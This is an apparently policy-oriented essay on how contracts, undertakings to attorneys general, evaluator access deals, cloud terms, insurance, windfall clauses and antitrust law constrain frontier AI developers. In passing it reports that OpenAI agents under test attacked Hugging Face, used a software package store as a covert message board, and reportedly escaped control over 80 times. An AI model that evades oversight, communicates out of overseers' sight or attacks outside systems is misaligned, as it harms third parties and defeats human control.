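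The October 2025 version, which OpenAI (2025) summarised when it was signed, included two terms on building and releasing models. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared it, Microsoft's use of computing power would be subject to thresholds. And OpenAI could release a model's weights for download only if the model met certain capability criteria. OpenAI gave no figures for either term, but said the computing thresholds were far larger than the systems then used to train leading models, so they probably limited nothing at the time.

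Only Microsoft or OpenAI could have sued over these terms, for damages or an injunction, and the two companies could rewrite them by agreement, as they did in April 2026. OpenAI (2026) described the revenue payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) take to mean that the AGI clause is gone. The announcement does not mention the computing thresholds or the capability criteria either, so outsiders cannot tell whether they survived.

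No public evidence suggests that any of these terms has delayed a model. Even on ordinary commercial matters, Microsoft and OpenAI have preferred to renegotiate. Directions on Microsoft reports that Microsoft hinted it might dispute a deal between OpenAI and Amazon but took no legal action.

### Why no contract can cover everything

Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't settle what each side must do in every situation that might arise. All real contracts are incomplete, and one about frontier AI would have too many possible situations to cover. Suppose the parties describe a model with 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether it can find unknown software flaws and whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. Those facts can combine in 1,048,576 (2^20) ways, and a complete contract would need an instruction for each.

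A contract can cover only the facts its drafters know to matter. Before July 2026, probably no one would have thought to write a clause about agents using a store of software packages as a message board, as the agents in OpenAI's test did. Other facts are easy to name but hard to prove. A contract could require a developer to take warnings from its safety staff seriously, but a judge would struggle to decide whether the developer had.

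In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued that what matters is who makes the decisions a contract doesn't cover. They called this power the residual right of control, and it normally belongs to whoever owns the asset. A developer owns its model and controls the computers it runs on. If a contract requires testing whether the model can help with biological weapons but doesn't require testing for hacking, the developer decides whether to test for hacking.

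Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, applied this theory to AI systems themselves in their 2019 paper *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. They compare a designer's instructions to an incomplete employment contract. A robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room may knock over a vase in its path, because the reward doesn't mention the vase. A human worker would walk round it. The worker's contract doesn't mention the vase either, but the worker, the employer and any court hearing a dispute would assume a duty not to break the employer's things.

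When a contract between two companies about an AI system leaves a gap, courts fill it by asking what is customary in the trade or what reasonable parties would have meant. There is no settled answer yet about how many agents a company may test at once or how long it may leave them unmonitored, and a custom that develops around one generation of models may be of little use for the next.

The parties can renegotiate, as Microsoft and OpenAI did, but then the party with more bargaining power at that point gets its way, and people outside the contract still have no say. Alternatively, the contract can name a trustworthy person or body to decide, instead of trying to list events. The panel that was to verify AGI was a small step in this direction, and OpenAI's agreement with California goes much further.

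### OpenAI's undertakings to two attorneys general

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2025 it wanted to reorganise the business that the nonprofit controls. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, have legal powers over charities, so OpenAI needed them not to object. Both asked for commitments in return.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, gives the OpenAI nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee authority to require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even if the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The memorandum doesn't define a dangerous model. On safety and security issues, the directors of the business may consider only OpenAI's mission, not what its shareholders would earn. The nonprofit and the business must also sign a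 contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the business's actions on safety.

This is roughly the right arrangement under Grossman and Hart's theory. At least on paper, it moves decisions in unforeseen cases away from the people with the strongest financial interest.

The memorandum is also harder to escape than a use policy. It ends only if both sides agree in writing, and a San Francisco court hears any disputes. It sets no penalty, so the most likely remedy is a court order requiring OpenAI to do what it promised.

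Making a public official a party to a contract helps with the problem of privity, the rule that generally only the parties can enforce a contract. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's intended beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". No other agreement about frontier AI gives so many outsiders a representative.

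But those people depend on the official to act. In May 2026 a coalition of campaigners could only ask California to check whether OpenAI was keeping its commitments. Economic Security Project, which has a group in the coalition, published the requests. Elon Musk had tried to enforce OpenAI's founding purpose himself, claiming that the company took his money and then abandoned its nonprofit mission. A jury decided that he had sued too late, according to The Sacramento Bee (2026).

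There is some evidence that the undertakings have changed OpenAI's behaviour, though not yet its decisions about a model. According to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review by campaigners, the memorandum required another director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, and the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, about six weeks before the deadline. The review adds that nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the board of the business, so the nonprofit is supervising a business run mostly by its own directors.

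The memorandum lets the nonprofit demand staff and other resources from the business to support its mission, and the nonprofit's board has the final word if the two disagree about what it needs. But the board can choose not to ask, so the campaigners are not quite right when they also say that the memorandum requires the nonprofit to staff the safety committee properly.

When the new structure was just being agreed, Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025)). In the year since, there seems to be no public record of the safety committee using its power to halt a release.

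The Hugging Face attack also exposed a gap in the memorandum. The strongest measure it lists is halting a release, but the danger in July came from agents that OpenAI was still testing. The committee oversees development as well as release, so California could argue that the committee's power to require safety measures also covers tests. OpenAI could reply that the parties would have mentioned halting a test if they had meant to include it.

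After the attack, both states turned to powers that don't depend on the agreement. Delaware served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). California sued on 16 November (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them anyway, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

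These are one side's allegations, but the choice of law points to a limit of the memorandum, which doesn't provide the civil penalties the state wanted. The memorandum does promise the attorney general quarterly meetings with senior staff and timely information about OpenAI's operations. Yet the state accuses the company of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. If that is accurate, the state had not learned what it needed to know from the meetings.

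### What outside evaluators may see and say

A safety committee or an attorney general can act only on what they know, and a developer knows far more about its models than they do. Access agreements are meant to narrow that gap by letting independent researchers examine a model under agreed conditions.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is unusually well documented. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI twice invited them back and gave them more data when they pointed out gaps. The investigators took no payment, though they used free access to OpenAI's models worth an estimated $400,000.

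However, OpenAI set the dates, and its agreement with the investigators limited the questions they covered. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists what the agreement left out, including two questions a regulator would probably ask first, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned fixes were adequate.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the terms. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. It also admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its judgement calls while drafting.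 METR stands by its findings, but an evaluator that depends on a developer's permission has a reason to be lenient towards that developer.

Evaluators can get better terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and look at non-public evidence for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies could decide which of that evidence METR disclosed, but METR says they had no editorial control over the report. One reason may be that four companies took part, which would make it more embarrassing for any one of them to insist on rewriting the report.

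Even on these terms, the contract mostly restricts the evaluator. A developer could sue over leaked secrets and seek damages or an order against publication. The evaluator has no right to delay a model it considers unsafe unless the developer promised one, and nothing in METR's description of its terms suggests that OpenAI did. METR also tells its own staff, in *How we protect confidential information* (2026), not to comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information, so some of the outsiders who know these models best are less free than most to discuss them.

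OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 in a dispute over confidentiality. The company said that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

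OpenAI denies that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but it hasn't said what the three disclosed, so outsiders cannot judge whether they broke the rules. A developer can enforce confidentiality against its own staff quickly, because a US employer can generally dismiss someone without first proving a breach to a court. The letter warned that the company's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If so, the access agreements will also be less useful, because evaluators learn a great deal from employees who feel free to talk.

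### Cloud providers and insurers

A company that rents computers to an AI developer can cut the developer off. In January 2021, Amazon's cloud business cut off the social network Parler over violent posts that Parler had failed to remove, and a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service. The large cloud providers' terms also forbid customers to break into other people's systems, so a provider could probably suspend a customer that used its rented computers for an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

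No cloud provider appears to have stopped a frontier training run on safety grounds. One difficulty is that a provider can easily measure how much computing a customer uses but not what the customer's model is learning to do. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could keep records, verify customers' identities and sometimes enforce rules, but as part of government regulation rather than on their own.

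The providers would also lose too much money by halting a major customer's training. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was worth about $135 billion. If Microsoft halted OpenAI's training, it would give up revenue and reduce the value of its own shares, and OpenAI could take its business to Amazon, which has said it plans to invest $50 billion in the company. A developer such as Google, which trains models in its own data centres, has no outside provider that could halt its training.

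An insurer has a better motive, because it pays when something goes wrong. Fire insurers have long made sprinklers a condition of cover, and an AI insurer could similarly insist that a developer keep its tests off the internet. If the developer ignored the condition, the insurer could refuse to pay a claim, which would be a strong incentive for a company that needed the cover. However, the insurer could not order anyone to stop a test.

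So far the insurance industry has been moving away from covering AI risks. Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. These mostly affect businesses that use AI, but they show that insurers can respond to a risk they can't price by excluding it. An insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to inspect how anyone manages it. The uninsured company might become more careful because its own money is at stake, but not about harms too large for it to pay for.

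### The windfall clause

Some proposals address the potential profits from AI rather than its training. *The Windfall Clause*, a 2020 report by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposed that AI companies promise to give away part of any extreme profits they later earn, such as profits above 1 percent of the world's economic output. They argue that companies should find this easier to accept now, while such profits are unlikely, than after a company has earned them.

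Suppose world output is $120 trillion a year and a company has promised to pay out a fifth of any profit above 1 percent of world output, a threshold of $1.2 trillion. If it made a profit of $2 trillion, it would owe a fifth of the $800 billion above the threshold, which is $160 billion. It would owe nothing on a profit of $1 trillion, even though that is far more than any company makes today.

Sharing the prize probably wouldn't give companies much less reason to rush. The company in the example keeps $1.84 trillion, so it still has an enormous incentive to finish first.

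The clause also needs a recipient who can enforce it. If it were drafted as a binding contract and named a charitable trust as the recipient, the trust could sue for the money. A general pledge to benefit humanity would leave nobody with a clear claim. Shareholders might object to giving the money away, although O'Keefe and colleagues think American corporate law gives directors enough freedom to agree to the clause.

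No major developer is known to have signed a windfall clause. OpenAI once had something close to one, a cap on what its investors could earn, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit. The 2025 restructuring replaced this with ordinary shares and gave the nonprofit a large stake. The nonprofit may benefit from the exchange, but OpenAI removed the cap before any money had gone to the nonprofit under it, and well before earning the kind of profits it was designed for.

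### Promises that aren't contracts

Most of what developers have said about training and release appears in safety frameworks, which they publish and can revise. Anthropic's first framework, in 2023, committed it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. A new version in February 2026 dropped that unilateral commitment. The company reasoned that stopping alone would do little good if less careful rivals carried on.

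The reasoning may be correct, and a company that follows it may be acting in good faith. But nobody outside Anthropic could hold it to its original promise, and it had always kept the right to revise its policy. OpenAI added a similar exception to its own framework in April 2025, saying it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

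A published promise can have some legal force even without a contract or a law like SB 53 that requires the company to follow it. California's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by claiming that it tested models in secure environments with constant oversight. If a court agrees, developers will have to be more careful that their assurances are true, though they could also respond by giving fewer.

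The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is a promise of the same kind. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. According to The Next Web's report, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and "where appropriate" lets developers decide whether to allow testing, as they already could.

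### Could rival developers agree to slow down?

Anthropic and OpenAI both pointed to their rivals as a reason for weaker promises, so the obvious remedy is a contract between the rivals. Suppose two developers are deciding whether to delay their next models for safety work, and the table shows what each would gain, in billions of dollars. (The figures are invented.)

| | B slows down | B carries on |
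| --- | --- | --- |
| A slows down | A gains 3, B gains 3 | A gains 0, B gains 4 |
| A carries on | A gains 4, B gains 0 | A gains 2, B gains 2 |

Developers A and B each earn more by carrying on, whatever the other does, so both carry on and get $2 billion each, although both would have preferred to slow down and get $3 billion. A contract can fix this if breaking it costs enough. With a penalty of $1.5 billion, a developer that cheated while the other complied would get $2.5 billion, less than the $3 billion it would get by complying. But if cheating were detected only half the time, the expected penalty would be $750 million and cheating would pay again. The penalty would then have to exceed $2 billion, or the parties would need a better way to inspect each other's data centres.

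In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett describe a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it and tells the other developers, who pause similar work until someone has dealt with the danger. They consider voluntary, contractual and statutory versions of the scheme, and one in which all the developers hire the same auditor.

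OpenAI's charter includes a looser promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. California's memorandum requires the business to publish the charter. But OpenAI made the promise to no particular rival and decides for itself which projects are value-aligned, so it's hard to see which company could sue to enforce it.

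A more specific agreement would raise antitrust problems. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact between competitors to hold back their products is a classic example. In 1969 the US government sued the country's largest carmakers, accusing them of agreeing to delay equipment that reduced pollution. They settled without admitting wrongdoing. AI companies could find it hard to distinguish an agreement to delay AI from the one the carmakers allegedly made.

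The AI developers could argue that the carmakers were allegedly delaying a safety improvement, while they would be delaying the hazard itself. But the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* in 1978. The engineers had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that competitors cannot defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. If a court took the same view of a pause, the developers could face heavy damages. The contract would also be unenforceable, so the other companies would have no legal remedy under it against one that broke it.

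The antitrust objection is weaker against narrower agreements. Courts often weigh the benefits of cooperation between competitors against the harm, and they have tolerated private safety standards when the process for setting them is fair. Developers could probably agree on a common test for hacking ability, have an independent body run it, and warn each other about incidents. Each company would still decide what to build and how fast. Developers could also ask the Justice Department for a letter saying whether it would challenge a plan, although the letter would not stop a private company from suing.

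A promise among competing developers not to train models above a certain size is much more vulnerable to antitrust challenge than the modest forms of cooperation the law permits, because it directly limits what competitors produce. It is also the kind of agreement that would do most to slow a race. The legal risk is therefore a problem if AI is as dangerous as some developers say.

Even if an agreement to pause survived in court, it would bind only the companies that signed it, and a developer that stayed out could use the time to catch up. The signatories would therefore want a law that applied to everyone. American antitrust law generally lets competitors lobby together for legislation, even legislation that would limit competition.
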